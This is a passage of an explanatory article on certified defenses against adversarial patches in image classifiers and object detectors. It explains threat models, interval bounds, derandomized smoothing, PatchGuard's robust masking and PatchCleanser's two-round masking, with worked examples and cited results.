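# Certified defenses against adversarial patches and camouflage in object detection

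## Patch attacks, object detectors and what a certificate promises

Object detection is the computer-vision task of finding the objects in an image and naming them. Driver-assistance systems use it to find pedestrians and other cars, and analysts use it to count vehicles in aerial photographs. The neural networks that detect objects are known to be vulnerable to adversarial patches. An adversarial patch is a pattern that fills only one small region of the image but is designed by an attacker to make the network err, for instance by missing a person in plain view.

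A certified defense provides a proof that, for a particular image or a particular object in it, no patch within stated limits can change the protected part of the output. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) gave the first such proof for image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) gave the first for object detectors.

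### Printed patches

To make a patch, an attacker with a copy of the network typically starts with a square of random noise and pastes it into many pictures. The attacker then computes which small change to each pixel of the square would damage the network's output most, makes those changes, and repeats. A patch that works on screen may fail when printed. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how attackers guard against this. They average the damage over random changes of lighting and viewing angle, and they penalize colours that a printer cannot reproduce and abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels that a camera would blur away.

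The threat is practical because, at the moment of attack, the attacker needs only a printer and some tape, not access to the camera or the computer behind it. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, list more than sixty physical attacks, including patches, stickers, clothing and projected light. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), printed patches hid people from detectors most reliably at 1 to 1.5 metres and face on, and still worked at 30 degrees to the side. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, put printed patterns on and around real cars and filmed them from roughly 40 and 60 metres up. The detector's score for the presence of an object fell to between 0.20 and 0.75 of its normal value. These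 trials used only a handful of cars or people and their results vary widely, but they show that the effect can survive printing, weather and capture by a camera.

### What a detector outputs, and how it can go wrong

A detector returns a list of boxes, each with four coordinates, a class label such as "car", and a confidence between 0 and 1. Many detectors first propose far more boxes than there are objects. A step called non-maximum suppression then keeps the most confident box in each cluster and deletes its near-duplicates. The user sets a confidence cutoff and ignores boxes below it.

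To score the list, an evaluator compares it with boxes that people have drawn by hand. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU): the area that two boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together. A predicted box is a true positive (TP) if its label is right and its IoU with a hand-drawn box passes a threshold, often 0.5. Any other predicted box is a false positive (FP), and an object without a true positive is a false negative (FN). Then

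precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Suppose a street scene has ten pedestrians and the detector draws eight boxes, six of them correct. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%. With a lower confidence cutoff, the detector usually finds more pedestrians but also makes more mistakes. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off by averaging precision over the levels of recall that the detector reaches as the cutoff falls. "AP@0.5" means AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Some papers use "mean average precision" (mAP) to mean AP averaged over classes, while Nguyen and colleagues average it over IoU thresholds.

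Attacks on object detectors fall into three main types. A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object, which adds false negatives and lowers recall. A phantom-object attack, which many papers call an appearing attack, makes it report an object that is not there, which adds false positives and lowers precision. A wrong-label attack leaves a box on the object but changes its label, which the usual scoring counts as both a false positive and a false negative. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) gives a small example with a printed patch. The detector recognized a bottle with confidence above 0.90, but when the patch was added it reported a chair with confidence 0.59. On two other bottles, the same patch degraded the box but did not change the label.

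Most certified work on detectors concerns hiding attacks. Xiang and Mittal defend this priority by arguing that no later step can recover an object the detector misses, whereas a car that mistakes another car for a pedestrian will still brake. Where the label matters, as with traffic signs, they suggest passing the box to a separate robust classifier. Their argument is reasonable for wrong labels, at least on the road, but it does not address phantom objects, which can also be dangerous if they make a car brake hard for a pedestrian who does not exist.

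### The threat model

A proof needs an exact statement of what the attacker may do. Let x be the original image. Let r be a grid of the same size, with 0 at every pixel inside the patch region and 1 everywhere else. Let x″ be any image at all, of the attacker's choosing. The attacked image is

x′ = r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ x″,  for some r in R

where ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Outside the region the original pixels survive untouched, and inside it the attacker's pixels replace them. The attacker may use any region r from an allowed set R. We can write A(x) for the set of all images x′ that the attacker can produce from x in this way.

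The formula allows any patch content, including patterns that look unnatural or can't be printed. The only restrictions are in R, which fixes the number of patches and their size, shape and place. A common choice is a single square that covers 1% or 2% of the pixels and can lie anywhere. For detectors, *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) splits the possible places into far-patch (away from the object), close-patch (near it) and over-patch (on top of it). A larger R makes the certificate stronger but harder to prove. Chiang and colleagues point out that a certificate against a square also holds against any smaller shape that fits inside it, because an attacker who controls the square can leave part of it unchanged.

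### What "for all" buys

For a defended model F, the certificate on an image x is the statement that F(x′) = F(x) for all x′ in A(x). Testing cannot establish this. Even in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a 5 by 5 patch has 28 × 28 = 784 possible positions, and at each one its 75 colour values can take more than 10^180 combinations. A tester tries a few thousand of these, picked by some search method, so passing the test shows only that this method did not find a successful attack.

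The early history of the field shows how little this can be worth. Chiang and colleagues examined two defenses that clean up the image before the classifier receives it. Local Gradient Smoothing dims regions where colours change sharply from pixel to pixel, as they do inside a patch. Digital Watermarking finds and masks dense clusters of pixels to which the classifier's error is unusually sensitive. Both had good published results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and the new tests mostly reproduced them. Chiang and colleagues then adapted the attack to account for the cleaning step. For the smoothing defense, they computed the effect of each pixel change through both the smoothing and the classifier. Part of the watermarking defense has no usable derivative, so they treated that part as if it left the image unchanged when working out which pixels to alter. The table gives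 the share of images that each defended classifier still got right.

| Defense | Attack designed against | 42 × 42 patch | 52 × 52 patch | 60 × 60 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Gradient Smoothing | classifier only | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | classifier and defense | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Digital Watermarking | classifier only | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital Watermarking | classifier and defense | 13% | 8% | 5% |

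The smallest of these patches covers about 2% of the image, and the attacker could place it only in the corners. Even with these limits, an adaptive attacker, who knows the model and the defense in full and designs the patch against both, was enough to cause the collapse. The same paper's certificate, which tracks the range of values each part of a network can reach, was a response to this result.

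Newer uncertified defenses do better, but when Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared eleven defenses in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, adaptive attacks still got past many of the uncertified ones. PAD, which locates patches with a large segmentation model and blacks them out, resisted these attacks fairly well. They attribute this to the difficulty of optimizing a patch through such a complex model, which better attack methods might overcome. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), PAD often failed to find the patches of a newer attack in high-resolution driving scenes.

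The same benchmark also gives a reason to choose uncertified defenses. Against one published single-patch attack, Zheng and colleagues measured an AP for people of about 87% with the best uncertified defenses and 69% with the certified ObjectSeeker, compared with 32% for the undefended detector. Someone who expects only known attacks may reasonably prefer an uncertified defense. The certificate is for someone who expects the attacker to know how the defense works.

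### Measuring certified robustness

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the defended model classifies correctly and that carry a certificate. It is easy to confuse with accuracy measured under attack. Suppose a defended model is tested on ten labelled photographs. With no attacker, it classifies nine correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. The certification procedure succeeds on six of those nine, so certified accuracy is 60%. When a tester runs the best available attack on all ten, the model still classifies eight correctly, so its measured accuracy under attack is 80%.

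The accuracy against the best possible attacker is at least 60% and at most 80%. Two photographs survived the test without a certificate, and nobody knows whether they are safe or the attack was too weak. A better attack might reduce the 80% to 70% or 60%, but no attack within the threat model can reduce it below 60%.

In practice, the gap between measured and certified accuracy can be much wider. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied a certified masking defense to German traffic signs, with one square patch covering 2.4% of the image. With an ordinarily trained classifier, measured accuracy under attack was 74.6% and certified accuracy was 4.8%. Retraining the classifier on partly masked signs raised these figures to 85.7% and 60.0%. The retraining improved measured accuracy only moderately,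 but it extended the guarantee from very few of the signs to a majority. The test attack targeted the undefended classifier, so even the 85.7% probably overstates the system's robustness.

The counterpart for detectors is certified recall, the share of labelled objects that a detector provably still reports under any allowed attack. If a test set has 40 pedestrians and the procedure certifies 12, certified recall is 30%. The standard for "still reports" is looser than in ordinary scoring because a patch may cover much of the object. Xiang and colleagues require a box with the right label whose intersection over area, the fraction of the object's area that the box covers, exceeds a chosen threshold. Certified recall ignores false positives, so a useless detector that drew a box around the whole image for every class would score 100%. The metric is therefore informative only alongside the detector's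 ordinary precision on clean images.

Certificates also differ in what they guarantee under attack. Under certified recovery, the defense still returns the right output. Under certified detection, which refers to detecting attacks rather than objects, it either returns the right output or raises an alert. Certified detection is easier to achieve, but Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues note in their survey, *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, that an attacker can then force the system to raise constant alerts instead of giving an answer. That may be tolerable when a person can take over, but much less so in a driverless car. Such defenses also raise false alerts on clean images, and Xiang and colleagues fault three papers for leaving these out when reporting clean performance.

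### Limits that every certificate shares

A certificate covers only its stated threat model. A proof for one patch covering 2% of the image does not cover two patches, a 3% patch, or a pattern painted over a whole vehicle. A size limit is especially hard to apply on the road, because a sticker fills about four times as many pixels when the car is half as far away. Every proof has to limit the attacker in some way, since an attacker who could repaint the whole image could replace it with a picture of an empty street, leaving nothing to detect.

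Certificates also apply to individual images or, in object detection, to individual objects. A certified accuracy of 60% means that six in ten test images had a full guarantee and the other four had none. For images encountered after deployment, the figure is only an estimate, and *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) states that it does not aim to guarantee individual images in the wild. One difficulty is that a live image may already contain a patch, while the standard certification procedure starts from a clean image.

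Finally, the proof usually shows that the output is stable, not that it is correct. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) states that its theory concerns robustness and assumes a correct prediction on the clean image. A classifier that mistakes a bus for a truck may give the same wrong answer whatever patch anyone sticks on the bus. Certified accuracy also requires the prediction to match the label a person gave the test image, so it can never exceed clean accuracy. On a real street, there are no labels to check the predictions against.

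## Derandomized smoothing and PatchGuard: limiting how much a patch can touch

### Interval bounds: the first certificate

A certificate has to cover every possible patch content at every allowed position. Chiang and colleagues handled all the contents at once by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. For a given patch position, pixels outside the patch keep their known values, while pixels inside it can have any value from 0 to 1. The verifier then calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each unit of the network can reach. This technique, called interval bound propagation, already existed for attacks that change every pixel by a small amount.

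Suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b, where a and b can each be anything from 0 to 1. Its highest value is 2 (when a = 1 and b = 0) and its lowest is −3 (when a = 0 and b = 1). Many networks then replace negative values with zero, so the range passed to the next layer is 0 to 2. After the last layer, each class has a range of possible scores. If the lowest score of the correct class is at least as high as the highest score of every other class, no patch at this position can change the answer. The verifier repeats this at every position and issues a certificate only if all of them pass.

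The calculated ranges always contain the true ones, but they are often much wider because the method ignores how values depend on each other. For example, if two units always hold the same value between 0 and 1, subtracting one from the other always gives 0, but the interval rule gives a range of −1 to 1. This extra width builds up over the layers, so an ordinary network could rarely be certified. Chiang and colleagues therefore trained their networks to keep the final ranges apart, by penalizing small worst-case gaps between the correct class and the others.

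The training worked on small images but greatly reduced clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, the best network certified 30.3% of test images against a 5 × 5 patch. Its clean accuracy was 47.8%, while the same architecture reaches about 89% with ordinary training. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, certified accuracy was 60.4% and clean accuracy was 92.0%. The guarantee also carried over fairly well to other shapes. A CIFAR-10 network trained only against 25-pixel squares certified 25.1% to 30.7% of images against rectangles, lines, diamonds and parallelograms of about the same area.

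Computation was the other obstacle. Training against all 784 positions of a 5 × 5 patch took about 46 GPU-hours for a small network, and would have taken almost 15 days for the larger one that gave the best result. Chiang and colleagues shortened the training by using only a few positions at a time and checking all of them at the end. But a 32 × 32 patch has 37,249 positions in a 224 × 224 photograph, a common size for ImageNet, and the networks for such photographs are deeper, so the ranges have more layers to widen through. Chiang and colleagues called the method "unlikely to scale to ImageNet", and in their 2023 survey Xiang and colleagues found no later patch defense that used it.

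### Votes from narrow bands

In an ordinary network, a patch in one corner can influence almost every unit in the deeper layers, which is why the ranges grow so wide. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a defense that keeps most of the computation away from the patch. It classifies many narrow vertical bands of the image separately, each with the rest of the image blanked out. These classifications are counted as votes, and the class with the most votes wins. A patch can corrupt only the votes from the bands it touches.

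Derandomized smoothing takes its name from randomized smoothing, an older method that classifies many randomly altered copies of an image and returns the most common answer. Levine and Feizi had earlier used a version that keeps a few scattered pixels and deletes the rest. There are about 4 × 10^73 ways to keep 45 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit, so the defender can try only a sample of them, and the guarantee holds only with high probability. Scattered pixels are also more likely than a compact block to include part of the patch. On an 8 × 8 grid with a 3 × 3 patch, four randomly chosen pixels include at least one patch pixel 46% of the time, while a randomly placed 2 × 2 block overlaps the patch 25% of the time.

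Contiguous bands solve both problems. If bands that run off the right edge continue on the left, an image w pixels wide has only w bands of a given width, one starting at each column. The defender can classify all of them instead of a random sample, so the certificate is exact.

The proof needs only a count of the bands that a patch can touch. Let the patch cover columns i to i + m − 1, and let a band of width b cover columns x to x + b − 1. They overlap when the band starts no later than the patch ends, and ends no earlier than the patch starts:

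i − b + 1 ≤ x ≤ i + m − 1

There are m + b − 1 whole numbers in this range. Call this number Δ. In the worst case, the attacker takes Δ votes away from the leading class and gives all of them to one rival, which changes the gap between them by 2Δ. So if n(c) is the number of votes for class c on the clean image, and

n(c) > n(c′) + 2Δ  for every other class c′,

then c still wins, whatever the patch contains and wherever it is.

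For a 32-pixel image with bands 4 pixels wide and a 5 × 5 patch, Δ = 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, so the leading class needs a lead of more than 16 of the 32 votes. If 25 bands vote "car" and 7 vote "truck", the lead is 18. The worst patch turns 8 of the car votes into truck votes, and "car" still wins by 17 to 15. With 22 votes to 10, the same patch could make "truck" win by 18 to 14, so there is no certificate. The leading class needs fewer votes if its opponents are divided. With 20 votes for "car" and 3 for each of four other classes, the lead is 17, and the worst outcome is 12 to 11. (Ties go to whichever class comes first in a fixed list, so a lead of exactly 16 is enough for some classes.)

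Because the count involves only columns, the height of the patch doesn't matter. The certificate for a 5 × 5 patch also covers a strip 5 pixels wide that runs from the top of the image to the bottom. But it doesn't cover a horizontal line one pixel high that crosses the whole image, because that line touches every band, or an attack that changes every pixel slightly. When Levine and Feizi tested an attack of the second kind, their defended model did somewhat worse than an undefended one.

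The main design choice is the width of the bands. A wider band shows the network more of the object, so more votes are right, but the patch also touches more bands. The table gives results for a 5 × 5 patch on the CIFAR-10 images that Levine and Feizi used to choose their settings.

| Band width | Bands touched | Lead needed (of 32) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | more than 10 | 72.6% | 50.9% |
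| 4 | 8 | more than 16 | 84.0% | 58.1% |
| 8 | 12 | more than 24 | 90.7% | 52.9% |
| 11 | 15 | more than 30 | 92.3% | 45.1% |

On separate test images, bands of width 4 gave 83.8% clean accuracy and 57.6% certified accuracy, nearly double the certified accuracy of interval bounds. Training took about 2.5 GPU-hours instead of 15.4. On MNIST, interval bounds still had higher certified accuracy, at 60.4% compared with 52.4%.

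Levine and Feizi also tried square blocks in place of bands. Blocks did slightly worse on CIFAR-10, and they took almost 30 times as long because a block can start at any pixel, not just at any column.

Smoothing was also the first of these methods to certify ImageNet photographs. Against a patch covering 2% of the image, it certified only 13.9% of them, with a clean accuracy of 44.6%. Each photograph required 299 classifications and about 2.5 seconds of GPU time.

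Requiring a 2Δ lead is stricter than necessary because it assumes that every band the patch touches was voting for the leading class. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with eleven votes in a row, where C is correct and W is wrong: C C W C C W C C W C C. The correct class leads by 5. If a patch can corrupt three neighbouring votes, the simple rule requires a lead of more than 6, so it does not certify this prediction. But any three neighbouring votes here include one that is already wrong, so the attacker can flip at most two correct votes, and the correct class still wins by 6 to 5.

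A more precise check therefore tests each patch position separately, counting only the untouched votes for the correct class, giving every touched vote to the rival, and comparing the totals. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, describe this as the second of two standard ways to certify a vote.

### What vision transformers changed

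The defense depends on how well a network can classify a narrow band. Levine and Feizi used ResNets, convolutional networks in which each layer combines values from small neighbourhoods of the layer below, so the network combines information from distant parts of the image only after many layers. On a band, most of this computation processes blank pixels. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, replaced the ResNet with a vision transformer and kept the same voting rule and proof.

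A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares and turns each into a list of numbers, called a token, that also records where the square was. At every layer, each token can draw on every other token, however far apart they are. This suits bands, because the top and bottom of a band can be compared from the first layer on. It also lets the defender leave out tokens for completely blank squares. A 224 × 224 image cut into 16-pixel squares has 196 tokens, but a band 19 pixels wide usually touches only 28 of them. Salman and colleagues found that leaving out the blank tokens hardly changed accuracy.

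With 19-pixel bands and a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet photograph, a ResNet-50 certified 18.3% of images and a transformer of similar size certified 31.6%. Clean accuracy was 51.5% for the ResNet and 63.5% for the transformer. Some of the gap in certified images comes from the band width, which suited the transformer better. When Salman and colleagues trained the ResNet on 37-pixel bands, it certified 27%, about 6 percentage points less than the transformer. They also found that stopping the ResNet's training earlier improved on Levine and Feizi's published results, so those results understate what smoothing could do even with a convolutional network.

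To save more time, they used only every tenth band. If the bands start s pixels apart, a patch can touch at most

⌈(m + b − 1) / s⌉

of them, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a 32-pixel patch, 19-pixel bands and s = 10, this is 5. There are now only about 22 votes, so the required lead falls in step with the number of classifications. The rounding has an odd effect on the results. Their largest transformer certified exactly the same share of images, 36.9%, against patches covering 1% and 2% of the image, because both sizes can touch five bands.

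Salman and colleagues describe the clean accuracy of their best models as comparable to that of ordinary ones. With 37-pixel bands, the largest transformer reached 73.2%, only 3 points below an undefended ResNet-50. But the same transformer reaches 81.8% without the defense, so the defense lowers its accuracy by more than 8 points. This is the fairer comparison for someone who already has the transformer and is deciding whether to add the defense.

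### PatchGuard: small receptive fields

Classifying hundreds of bands separately is slow. PatchGuard restricts the patch in a similar way with a single pass through one network. The receptive field of an internal feature is the part of the image that can influence it. In a ResNet-50, each feature in the last layer has a receptive field of 483 × 483 pixels, larger than the 224 × 224 image, so even a small patch falls within the receptive fields of most features. Xiang and colleagues instead used BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50 in which many layers no longer mix neighbouring values. In the version they mainly used, each feature depends on only 17 × 17 pixels. The features form a 26 × 26 grid over the image, and each one gives a score for every class.

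The number of features that a patch can corrupt follows from the same argument as for bands. Consider one row of the grid. Let p be the width of the patch, r the width of the receptive field, and s the stride, which is the distance in pixels between neighbouring receptive fields. A receptive field overlaps the patch if its left edge lies in a certain stretch of p + r − 1 consecutive pixels. The left edges are s pixels apart, so the largest number that can fall in this stretch is

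w = ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

BagNet has a stride of 8, so a 32-pixel patch can affect at most ⌈(32 + 17 − 1) / 8⌉ = 6 features in each direction. That is a 6 × 6 window, or 36 of the 676 features.

Small receptive fields alone don't protect the network, because BagNet, like most classifiers, averages the scores over all features. When Xiang and colleagues attacked ordinary networks, the patches tended to produce a few extremely large scores for the wrong class. These scores have no upper limit, so 36 corrupted features can outweigh 640 uncorrupted ones. An earlier defense, Clipped BagNet, capped each feature's score. PatchGuard instead deletes the suspicious scores, in a step called robust masking.

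### Robust masking and its proof

Robust masking processes each class separately. It sets negative scores in the class's grid to zero, slides a w × w window over the grid to find the position with the highest total score, and deletes the scores in that window. It then adds up the scores that remain for each class and predicts the class with the highest total.

Here is a small example with one row of eight features, two classes, and a patch that can affect two neighbouring features.

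| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car (correct) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 26 |
| Truck | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

The attacker controls features 3 and 4, sets both "car" scores to 0 and raises both "truck" scores to 50. Simple addition now gives "truck" 106 and "car" 19. Robust masking deletes the two scores of 50, which leaves "truck" with 6. For "car", it deletes the highest pair, with scores of 4 and 3, which leaves 12, so "car" still wins.

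The attacker could try smaller scores to avoid deletion. Suppose the truck scores are 1 at feature 3 and 2 at feature 4, which add up to 3. The scores at features 1 and 2 also add up to 3, as do those at features 2 and 3, and no pair has a higher sum. Whichever of these three pairs is deleted, "truck" is again left with 6.

This is true in general. For a wrong class, let t be the total score outside the corrupted window, which the attacker can't change, and let e be the total inside it, which the attacker chooses freely. Robust masking deletes the window with the highest sum, e′. The corrupted window is one of the candidates, so e′ is at least as large as e. The remaining total is

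t + e − e′ ≤ t

However the attacker sets the scores, a wrong class can't end up with more than it already had outside the corrupted window.

For the correct class, the attacker wants the total left after masking to be as low as possible, and does this best by setting all the class's scores in the window affected by the patch to zero. Any score left there would raise the total before masking by that amount and the deleted window's sum by no more than that, so it could not lower the remaining total. Robust masking then deletes the window with the highest remaining sum. The correct class can therefore lose its original scores in two windows, the one affected by the patch and the one that the defense deletes by mistake.

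To certify an image, the procedure checks every possible position of the corrupted window. At each one, it uses only the scores from the clean image to compare the lowest possible total for the correct class with the highest possible total for each other class. In the example, "car" keeps at least 12 at all seven positions and "truck" never exceeds 7, so the image is certified.

In this form, robust masking deletes something from every image, attacked or not. Setting a threshold T restricts deletion to windows that hold more than a fraction T of the class's total score. An attacker can then stay just below the threshold, which raises the limit for a wrong class from t to t / (1 − T). On ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, a threshold of 0.6 raised clean accuracy only from 95.0% to 95.5%, while certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image fell from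 86.7% to 38.7%. Xiang and colleagues therefore kept the threshold at zero.

Because the correct class loses an extra window, PatchGuard continued training BagNet with the highest-scoring window for the correct class deleted, which taught it to draw evidence from more windows. On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy against a 2% patch from 13.3% to 26.0%. Clipped BagNet reached 7.1% in the same setting, so this training, rather than robust masking, accounts for much of PatchGuard's lead over it.

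### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The CIFAR-10 table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. PatchGuard appears twice because robust masking also works on the votes of bands.

| Defense on CIFAR-10 | 2 × 2 patch | 5 × 5 patch |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 65.8% / 51.9% | 47.8% / 30.3% |
| Derandomized smoothing | 83.9% / 68.9% | 83.9% / 56.2% |
| PatchGuard with BagNet | 84.5% / 63.8% | 83.9% / 47.3% |
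| PatchGuard with bands | 84.7% / 69.2% | 84.6% / 57.7% |
| Smoothed transformer (largest) | 90.8% / 78.1% | not reported |

The smoothing figures come from Xiang and colleagues' tests and differ slightly from Levine and Feizi's. Adding robust masking to smoothing gains only 1.5 points against the larger patch, so most of the protection comes from limiting how many votes the patch can touch. BagNet does worse than bands here, probably because a small square of such a tiny picture contains very little information.

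On ImageNet, the two older designs rank in the opposite order. Salman and colleagues collected these figures and timed all the models on a batch of 1,024 images.

| Model on ImageNet | Clean | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-50 | 76.1% | – | – | – | 0.67 |
| Undefended transformer | 81.8% | – | – | – | 0.95 |
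| Derandomized smoothing | 44.4% | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% | 149.5 |
| PatchGuard with BagNet | 54.1–55.1% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% | 3.05 |
| Smoothed transformer, 19-pixel bands | 69.3% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% | 31.5 |
| Smoothed transformer, 37-pixel bands | 73.2% | 43.0% | 38.2% | 34.1% | 58.7 |
| Smoothed transformer, every tenth 19-pixel band | 68.3% | 36.9% | 36.9% | 31.4% | 3.2 |

PatchGuard was about 50 times as fast as the original smoothing defense and certified nearly twice as many images. Xiang and colleagues found that robust masking added 4.5 milliseconds per image to BagNet's 12.1. A year later, the smoothed transformer using every tenth band ran at nearly the same speed as PatchGuard and did better in every other column of the table.

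The three certified figures for PatchGuard each use a different size for the deleted window, which the user has to choose in advance. Salman and colleagues call the guarantee brittle because a setting made for 2% patches certifies nothing against a 3% patch. Smoothing's votes don't depend on an assumed patch size, and a larger lead in votes covers a larger patch. PatchGuard's brittleness matters less in practice because a user can choose a generous window. On ImageNette, a window sized for 4.5% patches still certified 86.0% of images against a 1% patch, compared with 89.0% for a window of the exact size.

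Much larger patches are a problem for both designs. PatchGuard still certified 50.7% of ImageNette images against a 96 × 96 patch, which covers about 18% of the picture. But on full ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, Zhou and colleagues found that a transformer version of PatchGuard certified no images at this patch size.

CostCert is designed for systems that return a ranked list, such as a shopping app that suggests several products for a photograph, where it may be enough for the correct label to stay among the top k. The usual check compares classes in pairs, which overestimates what an attacker can do. Suppose "panda" has 9 votes, "cat" 4 and "dog" 4, and a patch can corrupt three of the panda votes. "Panda" falls to 6, and either "cat" or "dog" could rise to 7, so under the pairwise check both could overtake "panda". But the attacker can reassign only three votes and would need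 four to bring both rivals up to 6, so "panda" is certain to stay in the top two. By accounting for this limit, CostCert certified up to 57.3% of images for such lists against the 96-pixel patch.

### Why clean accuracy falls

Both designs rely on classifying small pieces of the image without the rest. A 17 × 17 square is about 0.6% of a 224 × 224 photograph and may show only fur, grass or a bit of metal. A 19-pixel band is about 8% of it. Adding up the scores can show that an image contains a lot of fur, but not how the ears, muzzle and legs are arranged, which often distinguishes one animal from another.

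The results support this explanation. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of images correctly, and BagNet without any defense classifies 56.5% correctly. Robust masking lowers accuracy by only another 1 to 2 points, so nearly all the loss comes from the small receptive fields rather than the deleted scores. On ImageNette, which has only ten easily distinguished classes, a small square is often enough to identify the class, and BagNet's accuracy is less than 4 points below the ResNet's.

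Larger receptive fields recover some of the accuracy, but then the patch reaches more features. Xiang and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with an 8 × 8 patch, after enlarging the pictures to 192 × 192 pixels:

| Receptive field | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 33 × 33 | 87.9% | 20.6% |
| 17 × 17 | 83.3% | 26.8% |
| 9 × 9 | 75.0% | 37.5% |

In their survey, Xiang and colleagues call this conflict between robustness and clean accuracy fundamental and "seemingly unresolvable". Transformers only reduced it. Smoothing with 19-pixel bands lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by about 25 points for the ResNet-50 and about 12 for the largest transformer. For a driverless car, even the smaller loss would mean many more mistakes when nobody is attacking. It also reduces the highest certified accuracy the model can reach.

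These results date from 2020 and 2021, and other designs have since surpassed them. PatchCleanser, which covers the image with two rounds of masks and places no restrictions on the classifier, reduced the loss of clean accuracy on ImageNet to about 1 point but requires many more classifications per image. PatchCURE later reintroduced small receptive fields to reduce this computation. Smoothing is still used as a baseline, partly because it can certify an image that already contains a patch, but in 2026 Zhou and colleagues still cited its low clean accuracy as the reason to seek an alternative.

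## PatchCleanser: removing the patch with two rounds of masks

PatchCleanser uses an ordinary classifier, without bands or small receptive fields. It covers a small square of the image with a blank mask, classifies what remains, and repeats this with the mask in other places. If a mask covers the entire patch, the attacker has no influence on that prediction because all the remaining pixels are genuine. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the method has to ensure that some mask covers it and then determine which predictions to trust.

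### A set of masks for every patch position

A covering mask set is a fixed set of masks in which at least one mask completely covers any allowed patch. If the masks were the same size as the patch, a 32 × 32 patch in a 224 × 224 image would require 37,249 masks, one for each possible position. Xiang and colleagues use fewer, larger masks.

Consider the columns first. Let the patch be p pixels wide, let the masks be m pixels wide, and let neighbouring masks start s pixels apart. A mask that starts at column a contains the patch if the patch starts anywhere from column a to column a + m − p. The next mask starts at a + s and contains patches that start there or later. No patch can slip between the two if a + m − p is at least a + s − 1, which gives

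m ≥ p + s − 1

The defender chooses how many masks to use in each direction, k, and calculates the rest from the image width n:

s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉,  m = p + s − 1

With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the stride is ⌈193 / 6⌉ = 33 and the masks are 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. They start at columns 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. The last mask starts at 160 instead of 165 so that it fits inside the image. A patch covering columns 50 to 81, for example, lies inside the second mask, which covers columns 33 to 96. The same calculation applies to the rows, so a 6 × 6 grid of square masks covers every possible position of the patch.

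Each of these masks hides about 8% of the image, four times the area of the patch. The defense also applies masks in pairs. The 36 masks form 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs of different masks, so the single masks and pairs together produce 666 different masked images.

### Why one round is not enough

Suppose a photograph shows a dog, and a patch makes the classifier predict "cat". One of the 36 masks covers the whole patch, and the classifier then predicts "dog". The other 35 leave at least part of the patch visible, and the prediction stays "cat", so a majority vote is wrong. With this grid, at most four masks can fully cover any one patch, so the attacker can influence at least 32 of the 36 predictions.

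Trusting the one label that disagrees with the rest doesn't work either. In an unattacked photograph of a cat, the same mask might hide the cat's face and make the classifier answer "dog". The 36 labels are then identical to those for the attacked dog, but "cat" is correct, so no rule that uses only these labels can be right both times. The attacker can also add confusion by producing a third label, such as "fox", under some of the masks. Xiang and Mittal use such an example to explain the problem in *Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*.

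Minority Reports, an earlier defense, uses one round of masks to detect attacks, raising an alert when the masked predictions disagree. Xiang and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with the same masks as PatchCleanser, against a patch covering 2% of the image. At its most cautious setting, it certified 74.3% of images, more than PatchCleanser did, but certified detection is a weaker guarantee because it allows an alert in place of a correct label. When they adjusted it to match PatchCleanser's clean accuracy of about 84%, both defenses certified around 60% of images, so PatchCleanser gave the stronger guarantee for almost the same share.

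### The second round and its proof

PatchCleanser settles disagreements by adding a second mask on top of the first. The full rule has three cases:

1. If all 36 one-mask predictions agree, return their label.
2. Otherwise, find the most common label. Take each mask that gave a different label and add every mask in the set to it in turn. If all the resulting two-mask predictions repeat the dissenting label, return that label.
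3. If no dissenting label passes this test, return the most common label.

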